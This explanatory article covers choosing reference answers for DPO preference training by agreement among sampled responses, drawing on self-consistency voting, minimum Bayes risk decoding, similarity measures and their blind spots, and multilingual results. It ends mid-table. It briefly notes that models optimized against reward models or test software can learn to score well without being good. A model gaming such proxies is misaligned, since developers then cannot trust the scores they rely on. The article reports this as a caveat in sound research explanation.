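# Choosing Reference Answers for Preference Training by Agreement Among Sampled Responses

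## What is a reference answer, and why choose it by agreement?

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, to predict text, and then adjust it to make its responses more useful or more accurate. One common way to adjust it is preference training, in which developers give the model two responses to the same question, one marked as better, and train it to respond more like the better one. A reference answer is a response used as the standard for deciding which is better. Developers score other responses to the same question by how well they match it.

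Reference answers usually come from an answer key or an expert, but they can also come from the model itself. A developer asks the model the same question many times and picks the response that agrees most with the others. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20% of the total. Two of the model's three responses arrive at $108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and arrives at $96. The reference answer is therefore $108, which is also the correct answer.

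### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A complete output produced this way is called a sampled response, or rollout. Two sampled responses to the same question may differ at an early token and end in different answers.

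Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. In the usual procedure, which *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) describes, the software divides every logit by the temperature *T* before applying softmax. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the same operation in terms of probabilities:

$$Q^{T}(x)=\frac{Q(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'}Q(x')^{1/T}}$$

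*Q(x)* is the model's original probability for token *x*, given the text so far, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. At *T* = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

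Choosing by agreement requires a temperature above zero, because at zero all the responses would be identical and their agreement would be uninformative. Higher temperatures make responses more varied but less reliable, and the best setting differs from model to model. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports that a single fixed temperature remains standard practice, and that mixing several typically brings modest gains over a single temperature tuned to the number of samples. However, that result concerns the chance that at least one sample succeeds, not whether the samples agree.

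### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The older way to learn from such pairs has two steps: developers train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses for quality, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs directly by minimizing this loss:

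$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here *ρ(y)* stands for the ratio of two probabilities of the same response, one from the model in training and one from a reference model:

$$\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The remaining symbols are as follows:

- *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen ("winning") response and *y_l* the rejected ("losing") one.
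- 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, gives to the whole response *y*.
- π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy from before training, gives to the same response.
- σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference model.

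Lowering the loss widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, with each measured against its probability under the reference model. When training begins, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.5, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.41. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order receive the most weight.

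The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can improve even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models on single prompts with one-token responses and saw the chosen token's probability fall by at least 0.21 in every run. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. Their analysis links larger drops in the chosen response's probability to greater similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Pairs from a single model therefore call for care, because its responses to one question may share most of their wording.

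The value of β also matters. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, varied it while training a translation model on pairs they had ranked by agreement, which they measured with BLEURT, an automatic metric of translation quality. With β at 0.1, the model was only weakly tied to the reference model, and training raised its BLEURT score from 60.3 to 64.5 at the expense of the translations, which became repetitive and scored much lower on two other metrics (BLEU fell from 16.4 to 9.9, COMET from 77.0 to 71.3). With β at 0.7, BLEURT still reached 63.3, BLEU stayed at 16.4 and COMET rose slightly.

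The reference model, written π_ref, is unrelated to a reference answer. A reference answer is a piece of text that belongs to one question, and developers use it before training to decide which responses to mark as chosen and rejected. The reference model is an entire network, used during training to limit drift. The same network is used for every question, and nobody treats its outputs as correct. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), it stays fixed while only the model in training changes. A developer could replace every reference answer in a dataset without changing the reference model.

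### Who decides which response is better?

The DPO loss doesn't determine which response should be *y_w*. In the original recipe, the model produces two responses and a human labeler picks one. Human labels can cover almost any kind of task, but they are slow and expensive to collect. They also get harder to supply as the responses grow longer and the questions approach the limits of the labelers' expertise.

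When a question has a definite answer, a gold label can replace the labeler. A gold label is a known correct answer from outside the model, and a program can check any number of responses against it. But every new question needs its own gold label, and a request for an essay or advice may have no single correct answer.

A reward model trained on human comparisons can score responses to questions that no labeler has seen. But its scores are a proxy for what people wanted, and a language model optimized heavily for them can learn to produce responses that score well without being good.

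The model can also grade its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and score each one on a five-point scale. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair for DPO and discarded ties. Over successive rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%. The gains did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, perhaps because a model that cannot solve a problem is no better at spotting a wrong solution to it.

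Choosing an answer by agreement requires less of the model than self-judging, because the model only has to answer the question repeatedly while a separate procedure compares the results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training signals, places agreement among the sources that do not rely mainly on human judgment, alongside the model's own confidence and the results of running code. The survey adds that agreement offers no independent guarantee of correctness. An agreed answer comes from the same distribution of responses that it will later help to correct, whereas a passing software test is evidence from outside the model.

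### From voting to training

The idea began as a way to answer questions, with no training involved. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to reason step by step, sampled 40 responses to each question, and returned the most common final answer. They called this method self-consistency. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B over greedy decoding from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of harder algebra questions.

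In a side experiment, they weighted each vote by the probability that the model gave to the response, adjusted for length, and accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed (74.1%). The model assigned about equal probability to its responses, including the wrong ones. How often an answer recurred separated good answers from bad, and the probability of any single response added almost nothing.

Self-consistency takes a lot of compute because every question needs dozens of responses. Wang and colleagues suggested that future work could use the agreed answers as training data, so that the model needs only one attempt. Huang and colleagues did this later the same year. They sampled 32 responses per training question from PaLM-540B at a temperature of 0.7, took the majority answer, and kept every response that reached it. They then fine-tuned the model on those responses without using any gold labels. The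 majority answer served as a pseudo-label, meaning an answer produced by the model and treated as correct in training, though Huang and colleagues note that it is "not necessarily a correct answer".

After this training, a single step-by-step response solved 73.5% of the GSM8K test questions, up from 56.5%. That gain was nearly as large as the one voting had given before training. Voting with the new model raised accuracy further, to 82.1%. The reasoning in the training responses mattered a good deal, since training on the final answers alone raised single-response accuracy to only 61.6%. Performance also rose on six tests outside the training set, which suggests that the model had not merely memorized its own answers.

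Huang and colleagues showed the model only responses to imitate, whereas preference methods also show it a response to avoid. By November 2023, Yang, Chen and colleagues were sampling sets of translations, ranking each by its average similarity to the others, and training with DPO on pairs from the ranking. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2025), Prasad, Yuan and colleagues applied the same principle to mathematics and logic puzzles.

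Recent papers continue both lines of work. *Better, Faster* (2026) uses Huang and colleagues' voted pseudo-label where gold labels are missing, and its results are slightly worse than with gold labels. *CoAct* (2026) pairs the most consistent response with the least consistent one but sends some of the cases with the weakest agreement to an outside labeler.

### Why agreement might track correctness

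Wang and colleagues started from the intuition that a problem with one right answer can often be solved in several sound ways, all of which reach that answer. Mistakes can happen at any step, and different mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Correct solutions should therefore agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, at 5% each. A single response is more likely to be wrong than right, but a vote among 40 responses will almost certainly pick the correct answer, because the correct answer only needs to be more common than any one wrong answer.

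This is an assumption, which Wang and colleagues introduced with "we hypothesize." They found that answers with a larger share of the votes were more often correct on GSM8K, and Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on its training questions. But this correlation was observed for particular models on a particular kind of problem, and random sampling does not guarantee it, because every response comes from the same network. If the 60% of responses that are wrong in the example all gave the same answer, the vote would usually pick that answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) makes the same point about later training methods, which implicitly treat the most frequent answer as a reliable label.

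### Chosen response or anchor

A developer can use the agreed response in two ways. The first is to make it the chosen member of a preference pair, as in *CoAct*. Its full text then enters the training data, and the model learns from its reasoning, style and any faults.

Alternatively, a developer can use the agreed response as an anchor for scoring the others. In TTRL, a reinforcement learning method that Yang, Fu and colleagues describe, a response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. To build preference pairs from an anchor, a developer marks the response closest to it as chosen and the most distant one as rejected. The pair need not include the anchor, which can even be in another language. Zhang, Liang and colleagues' *CM-Align* (2025), for example, uses an agreed English response to rank responses to the same question in Chinese or Spanish.

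For arithmetic, the two uses are nearly the same, since any response that ends in the agreed number matches it equally well. They differ more when responses are long or when the anchor and the responses differ in form. In those cases, an anchor is only as good as the similarity measure used to compare it with the responses. A wrong reference answer can push a correct response to the rejected side in either use, but a wrong anchor can do so in every language whose responses it ranks.

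## How is the most agreed-upon response found, and how does that differ from a majority vote?

The most agreed-upon response is the one that is most similar, on average, to the other responses to the same prompt. To find it, a developer needs a similarity measure, meaning a function that takes two responses and returns a higher number the more alike they are. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample *n* responses to the prompt.
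2. Compute the similarity of every pair of responses.
3. Average each response's similarity to the other *n* − 1. The result is its agreement score.
4. Take the response with the highest score.

In symbols, the agreement score of response *y_i* is

$$a_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(y_i,y_j)$$

where *s*(*y_i*, *y_j*) is the similarity between responses *i* and *j*. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, describe the winner as the medoid, or most central point, of the sample. Unlike a mean, a medoid is always a member of the set. This matters for text, since two essays have no average that anyone could read. Their version of the formula also counts each response's similarity to itself and divides by *n*. If every response has a similarity of 1 to itself, this changes the scores but not their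 order.

Comparing every pair among *n* responses takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 435 for 30 responses. Doubling the number of responses roughly quadruples the work. Some measures give a different value when the two texts swap places, and these need twice as many comparisons. The comparisons take little time if they only check whether two numbers are equal, but the time adds up with a slower measure. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared up to 405 translations of each sentence with one another, which took 164,025 comparisons by their count. They then scored 1,005 translations against only 100 samples each, which took 100,500 comparisons and gave better translations by the metric they used.

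### When the score becomes a majority vote

Suppose that the similarity of two responses is 1 if they end in the same final answer and 0 otherwise. If *v* of the *n* responses give a certain answer, each of them matches *v* − 1 others and has no similarity to the rest. Its agreement score is therefore

$$a_i=\frac{v-1}{n-1}$$

If 12 of 30 responses give the leading answer, each of the 12 matches 11 of the other 29 and scores 11/29, or about 0.38. A response with a unique answer scores 0. The score rises with the number of votes, so the answer with the most votes always scores highest, and the procedure is a majority vote. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) sets out this equivalence for self-consistency. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) extends it to weighted voting, in which some votes count more than others.

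A majority vote produces a final answer, such as $108, but a reference answer may need to be a complete response with its reasoning. Exact matching gives the same score to all 12 responses that reached the winning answer, so it can't choose among them. It also doesn't take their reasoning into account, so a response that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out scores as well as a sound one.

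### Five responses on which the rules disagree

The two rules can give different results when similarity can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives five responses. A1 and A2 are identical. B, C and D have a similarity of 0.7 to one another and 0.2 to A1 and A2.

| | A1 | A2 | B | C | D | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
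| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | 0.45 |

Suppose five sampled responses include two identical copies of A, plus B, C and D, which each have a similarity of 0.7 to one another and 0.2 to A. A wins an exact-match vote because it has two votes and the others have one each. But each copy of A has an average similarity to the other four responses of (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.40, while B, C and D each average (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.45, so one of those three is chosen under average similarity. A would win under both rules if B, C and D had a similarity below 0.6 to one another. It would also win under both if there were a third copy of A, which would raise A's score to 0.52 and lower the others' to 0.40.

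Which choice is better depends on what the 0.7 represents. Suppose the question is an arithmetic problem, and B, C and D set it up in similar words but arrive at 12, 15 and 17. At most one of these answers is right, and the similar wording is no evidence for any of them. Two responses arrived at A's number, so the vote's choice, A, is better.

Now suppose the question is why a bridge collapsed. B, C and D all blame metal fatigue, each in its own words, while A1 and A2 blame the wind in the same words. Three of the five responses support metal fatigue, but an exact-match vote counts them as three different answers. Here average similarity makes the better choice. (Sorting the responses by meaning before counting them would also work, if the sorting were reliable.)

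A vote therefore suits questions whose answers software can extract and for which a nearly correct answer is still wrong. Average similarity suits tasks in which the same content can be expressed in many ways, or in which a response can be partly right. For example, two good translations of a long sentence rarely match word for word but usually have a lot in common.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

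Choosing an output by its average similarity to others is the usual form of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Decoding means using a model's probabilities to choose an output text. In decision theory, the risk of a choice is the loss the chooser should expect from it, given what they don't know. According to Bertsch and colleagues, MBR decoding came into use in parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s and in machine translation soon after.

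Recent work usually describes the method in terms of utility, which is the opposite of loss. The utility *u*(*h*, *y*) is the benefit of giving output *h* when the ideal output would have been *y*. Nobody knows the ideal output, so MBR decoding uses the model's own probabilities as a guess about what it might be, and picks the output with the highest expected utility:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u(h,Y)\big]$$

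Here *x* is the prompt, π is the model's distribution over responses, and *Y* is a response drawn from it. A computer can't evaluate this formula exactly, because there are too many possible texts to consider as outputs or to average over. Instead, the developer draws *n* responses and considers only those as possible outputs. The same *n* responses also stand in for the ideal output. Each counts equally, since more probable responses will turn up more often in the sample. The estimated expected utility of each response is then its average similarity to the sample, which is the agreement score. The most agreed-upon response is therefore the sampled form of the MBR output, with the similarity measure as the utility.

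The candidates and the responses used to judge them don't have to be the same. Bertsch and colleagues recommend separate sets because the candidates should be good, while the judging set should represent everything the model might produce. For news summaries, they drew 30 candidates at a temperature of 0.5 and 30 judging samples without lowering the temperature. They used ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, as the utility. When compared with human-written summaries, the selected summaries scored 46.9 on ROUGE-1, while greedy decoding scored 44.0. The selected summaries also scored slightly higher on BERTScore, a neural measure not used to select them (88.4 against 88.0).

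More samples make the estimate more accurate, with diminishing returns. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove that, under certain assumptions, MBR decoding with *n* samples approaches the optimal choice at a rate of 1/√*n*. At that rate, halving the remaining gap takes four times as many samples. In Eikema and Aziz's translation experiments, quality still improved when they went from 30 samples to 405.

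Majority voting also fits into this framework. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes it as MBR decoding with exact match as the similarity. Under exact match, the expected utility of an output is its probability, so the best output is the most probable one. This works well for short answers, where the most probable answer may have a large share of the probability, but badly for long texts. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from several translation models. On sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations in a sample together accounted for an average of only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the languages. They argue that when probability is spread this thinly, the most probable translation is essentially arbitrary. Earlier research had found that it was often an empty string.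 An empty string has little in common with the other translations, so it ranks low on average similarity, however probable it is.

### When the winner is a compromise

Averaging has its own weakness when the responses fall into distinct groups. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidate responses, two give steps, three are emails and one combines the two. MBR decoding picks the combination, the only response that disobeys the prompt.

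The same thing can happen in the five-response example. Add a sixth response, E, that combines parts of both groups and has a similarity of 0.55 to every other response. E is selected because it scores 0.55, while B, C and D score 0.47 and A1 and A2 score 0.43, even though E isn't especially close to any of them. This may be acceptable if E gives either fatigue or wind as the possible cause, but not if it mixes two incompatible explanations.

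To see how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues generated 350,000 responses of known types. For one instruction, for example, they produced 25 one-sentence replies, 25 paragraphs, 25 lists and 25 tables. They then checked whether the overall winner would also have won among responses of its own type. It would have in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore as the measure and in 48.3% with BLEURT. These artificial sets had equal numbers of each type, whereas a real model might produce mostly one.

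A simple remedy is to ignore weak similarities, for example by counting every similarity below 0.6 as zero. E's score then falls to 0, A1 and A2 score 0.20, and B, C and D score highest at 0.28. On single-turn questions from MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, a cut-off of this kind raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, as judged by another language model. But it slightly lowered the win rate on multi-turn questions and on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval.

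### What different similarity measures miss

Bertsch and colleagues point out that MBR decoding inherits the weaknesses of its similarity measure. If the measure doesn't penalize a kind of error, responses with that error can be chosen. Yang and colleagues, who trained translation models on rankings by agreement, warn that such training could amplify undesirable language if the measure favors a consensus among similar bad translations.

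The simplest measure is final-answer match. Software extracts the final answer from each response, often with a text pattern, and checks whether two answers are equal. This measure ignores the reasoning and is sensitive to notation. A plain comparison of characters treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers and splits their votes. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had the same problem when they used software to check the numbers in translations. The software counted "15:00" as a wrong translation of "3 pm", and it wrongly flagged about 3% of all the numbers.

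A program has no final answer to extract, so developers sometimes compare the text of the code. Zhang and colleagues combine two measures of code similarity after removing comments and standardizing variable names. But text overlap is a poor guide to what a program does. Changing "<" to "<=" leaves the text almost intact but can break the program, while a loop and a recursive function can look quite different and always return the same result. In prose, overlap measures also miss synonyms. They can favor certain lengths too. For example, MBR decoding with BLEU selects translations that are too short.

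Neural metrics such as COMET handle synonyms better, because researchers train them to predict human ratings of translations. But they can miss small details that matter. Amrhein and Sennrich sampled 100 translations of each sentence and used COMET to choose the one that agreed most with the others. In one German sentence, a musician left a band in 1970, but the selected translation had 1980. In several such cases, most of the samples had the right number, so a vote on the number alone would have been correct. Overall, 7.2% of the numbers were wrong with one version of COMET and 16.6% with another, compared with 4.4% with BLEU. Retraining COMET on artificial examples of such errors reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

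For general text, a common choice is to compare sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a neural network called an encoder, that represents the content of a text. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *e_1* and *e_2*:

$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The encoder processes each response only once, so the comparisons take little compute. If all the embeddings have length 1, the most agreed-upon response is the one whose embedding points closest to the direction of the average embedding, so the software doesn't need to compare every pair.

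Embeddings often give little weight to a negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. The encoder gte-large-en-v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues use to compare English responses, gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.86 and the negation 0.95. Cao also tested a large set of sentence pairs. Even when people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in about 23% of cases. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case with another encoder, SONAR. Two long sentences that differed by two words had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

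Embeddings can also miss changed numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number (a 20% stake or a 5% stake). The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This evidence is indirect, because an agreement score compares answers with one another rather than with a question, but it suggests that embeddings often hold little usable information about a changed number.

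Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar meaning, since changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check meant to flag a rewritten instruction when its cosine similarity to the original fell too low. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a similarity of 0.96. These misses were partly due to the cut-off, which an agreement score doesn't have. Frias also found that the encoder matters. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind per task, and word overlap won't be matched this way in real responses.

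Suppose 18 of 30 responses say that two medicines are safe together, and 12 say that they are not. The 18 are worded in varied ways, and their similarity to one another is 0.86. The 12 use nearly the same stock warning, and their similarity to one another is 0.95. Because all 30 discuss the same topic, the similarity between any response in one group and any in the other is 0.85. The 18 then score about 0.856 and the 12 about 0.888. A minority response becomes the reference answer because the minority's wording is more uniform, whereas a majority vote on the conclusion would have chosen an answer saying the medicines are safe together.

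### Comparing programs by running them

Programs allow a more direct comparison, because a computer can run them and check whether they return the same outputs. Bertsch and colleagues list a 2022 method, MBR-Exec, that uses such matches as the utility in MBR decoding. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, use execution to build a reference for training when no tests are available:

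1. A language model writes a set of test inputs for a programming problem.
2. The model in training samples many programs that try to solve it.
3. Software runs every program on every input. For each input, the most common output becomes the expected output.

A program's score is the share of inputs on which it returns the expected output. A mathematics question is a special case with one test and no input, where the method is an ordinary majority vote.

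Because each input has its own vote, the resulting reference need not match any single program. Suppose the task is to square a number, the test inputs are 2, 3 and 4, and the model has written three faulty programs. The first returns 4, 9 and 0, the second 4, 7 and 16, and the third 5, 9 and 16. The most common outputs are 4, 9 and 16, which are all correct, although no program got all three right. Choosing the most agreed-upon program would not have worked, because all three are faulty. They also tie with an agreement score of 1/3, since each program agrees with each of the others on one input out of three. Sometimes no program passes every test, so Jiao and colleagues also accept programs that pass enough of them.

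The output that wins a vote can be wrong. Jiao and colleagues checked their tests against known correct programs for APPS, a collection of programming problems. In the first round, 62.7% of the expected outputs were right, compared with 82.4% when the stronger GPT-4o wrote the programs. Training on the self-made tests still raised the share of APPS problems solved from 15.4% to 17.4%, slightly above the 16.9% reached by training on the collection's own gold tests.

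The likely reason is that there were about ten self-made tests per problem but only about five gold ones, and a faulty program is more likely to pass when there are fewer tests. When Jiao and colleagues cut the self-made tests to no more than the number of gold tests, the result fell to 14.8%, below the starting point. Running the programs also can't reveal differences on untested inputs or show whether a program is easy to read.

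### Ties, duplicates and outliers

Exact matching makes ties unavoidable because all the responses that give the winning answer have the same score. Two different answers may also receive the same number of votes. In their mathematics experiments, Zhang and colleagues choose at random when several answers tie for first place. The choice among responses that give the winning answer matters only if the full text of the chosen response goes into the training data.

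Similarity measures finer than exact matching produce fewer exact ties, but the top scores may be so close that a few different samples would have changed the winner. If only two responses are sampled, they always tie under a symmetric measure because each one's score is its similarity to the other, so the method needs at least three. If every response has a different answer, exact matching scores them all 0 and gives no basis for choosing.

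Duplicates are usually worth keeping. How often the model repeats a response reflects the probability it assigns to that response, and both voting and MBR decoding depend on that probability. Removing duplicate answers before a vote would leave every answer with one vote. In the five-response example, removing A2 would reduce A1's score from 0.40 to 0.20 and raise the scores of B, C and D to about 0.53. Amrhein and Sennrich removed duplicates anyway, so that a translation would not score higher for matching copies of itself. They report that keeping duplicates did not affect their results. This is plausible for long translations, which rarely repeat exactly, but it would not hold for short answers.

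Outliers receive low scores because they resemble few other responses. Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions and measured each response's distance from the center of the sample, using the ten main dimensions of its embedding. The correlation between this distance and the agreement score was −0.85. A strong correlation is expected because both quantities come from the same embeddings, but it confirms that the method favors typical responses. They use this property to restrain a reward model by adding the agreement score to its reward.

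Favoring typical responses helps when the outliers are empty, garbled or off topic. But Bertsch and colleagues note that an output that differs from the consensus may be much better or much worse.

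## How does the reference become training data, and does it help?

Language models tend to answer better in English than in other languages, because developers have far more good training data in English. Zhang and colleagues designed CM-Align to narrow that gap with the model's own English responses. A developer needs the same question in several languages but no answer to it. The procedure has five steps:

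1. Sample 30 responses to the question in each language. The temperature is 0.5, and a second setting, a top-p of 0.9, limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.
2. Find the most agreed-upon English response and make it the reference answer.
3. Measure how similar each response, in every language, is to the reference answer.
4. Within each language, mark the closest response as chosen and the furthest as rejected.
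5. Train the model with DPO on the pairs from all the languages.

English also contributes training pairs. No English response can be closer to the reference answer than the reference itself, so the reference can be used as a chosen response. For Spanish or Russian, it serves only as a point of comparison for other responses.

### Measures, filtering and loss

The similarity measure depends on the task. For mathematics, software takes the last number in each response and picks the reference answer by majority vote, breaking ties at random. The rule is crude. It counts a response that ends "$108 for a family of 4" as a vote for 4, ignores minus signs, and treats a response without a number as 0. In another language, any response whose number matches the reference answer's can become the chosen one, and any other response can become the rejected one.

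For code, the similarity is 0.7 times CodeBLEU plus 0.3 times CodeBERTScore. CodeBLEU compares two programs by their shared token sequences, their syntax and their data flow, while CodeBERTScore compares their token embeddings. For general instructions, such as requests for advice or a short text, the similarity is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. One encoder compares the English responses with each other, and a multilingual encoder compares the winner with responses in other languages.

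If all 30 Chinese responses to a problem give the same number, they can't form a pair of chosen and rejected responses, so the software drops the problem for Chinese. This removes problems that the model always solves and those on which it always makes the same mistake.

The training loss adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

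Here |*y_w*| is the length of the chosen response in tokens. The added term falls only when the chosen response becomes more likely. It therefore works against the problem Razin and colleagues described, in which DPO widens the gap between two responses while making both less likely. The term's weight γ is 1 for mathematics, 0.1 for code and 0 for general instructions, where the loss is plain DPO.

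Zhang and colleagues tested three models: Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B from Meta, and Qwen2.5-3B from Alibaba. (3B means about 3 billion adjustable weights.) They started with 4,500 mathematics problems, 2,000 programming tasks and 1,500 general instructions in English, and used GPT-4o to translate them into Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. The method needs no gold labels, but it did rely on a stronger model to translate the questions. They also tested the models on languages absent from the training data, including German and Bengali.

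### Random, agreed and gold references

To isolate the contribution of agreement, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with three kinds of English reference and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They then measured accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in ten languages.

| English reference | Reference correct (%) | Five training languages (%) | Five other languages (%) | All ten (%) |
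|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 64.32 | 53.28 | 58.80 |
| Random response | 80.96 | 67.28 | 56.80 | 62.04 |
| Most agreed-upon response | 90.84 | 70.24 | 60.00 | 65.12 |
| Response matching the gold label | 100 | 72.32 | 59.36 | 65.84 |

References chosen by agreement were correct about ten percentage points more often than random ones, and the model trained with them scored three points higher. That is about four fifths of the improvement from replacing random references with gold ones. Random references produced about half of the total gain, since they were correct four times out of five.

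The ten-language average covers 2,500 answers, so the difference between agreed and random references is 77 answers, and the difference between agreed and gold references is 18. The same 250 problems appear in all ten languages, and the results have no margins of error. The 18-answer gap could easily be due to chance. In the five languages absent from training, the agreed references even did slightly better than the gold ones.

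For mathematics, the most agreed-upon response is the winner of a majority vote, so that experiment tests voting, and only the other two tasks test average similarity. Llama-3.2-3B solved 43.47% of the programming problems after training with random English references and 47.39% with agreed ones. For general instructions, its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 39.05% with random references and 42.81% with agreed ones. Agreed references improved results by three to four points over random ones on each of the three tasks. The untrained model solved 29.44% of the programming problems, so 14 of the 18 points gained there did not depend on agreement.

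Part of that large gain may come from better formatting rather than programming skill. A response from which software cannot extract a clean program will not closely resemble the reference answer, so it will tend to be used as the rejected response. Training would then teach the model to format its programs so that the test software can read them, which would raise the score without improving the programs. The experiments do not separate the effect of formatting from that of programming skill.

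### Comparison with MAPO and LIDR

Two earlier methods also treat English as the standard but take whatever English response the model gives. In *MAPO*, She, Zou and colleagues (2024) feed a non-English response to a translation model and compute the probability it assigns to the English response. A higher probability means a closer match, so the non-English response that yields the higher probability becomes the chosen one.

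Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, build preference pairs without scoring the responses. Their method, LIDR, has the model translate its English response into another language, such as German. The translation becomes the chosen response, and the model's original German response becomes the rejected one. For English questions, the original English response is chosen and a translation from another language is rejected. They checked these labels with GPT-4, which preferred the chosen response in 57% to 79% of the pairs, depending on the language.

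Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with CM-Align and with random pairs, in which the chosen and rejected responses are assigned at random. The figures, averaged over all test languages, are accuracy for mathematics, problems solved at the first attempt for code, and win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo for instructions.

| Task and model | Before | Random pairs | MAPO | LIDR | CM-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
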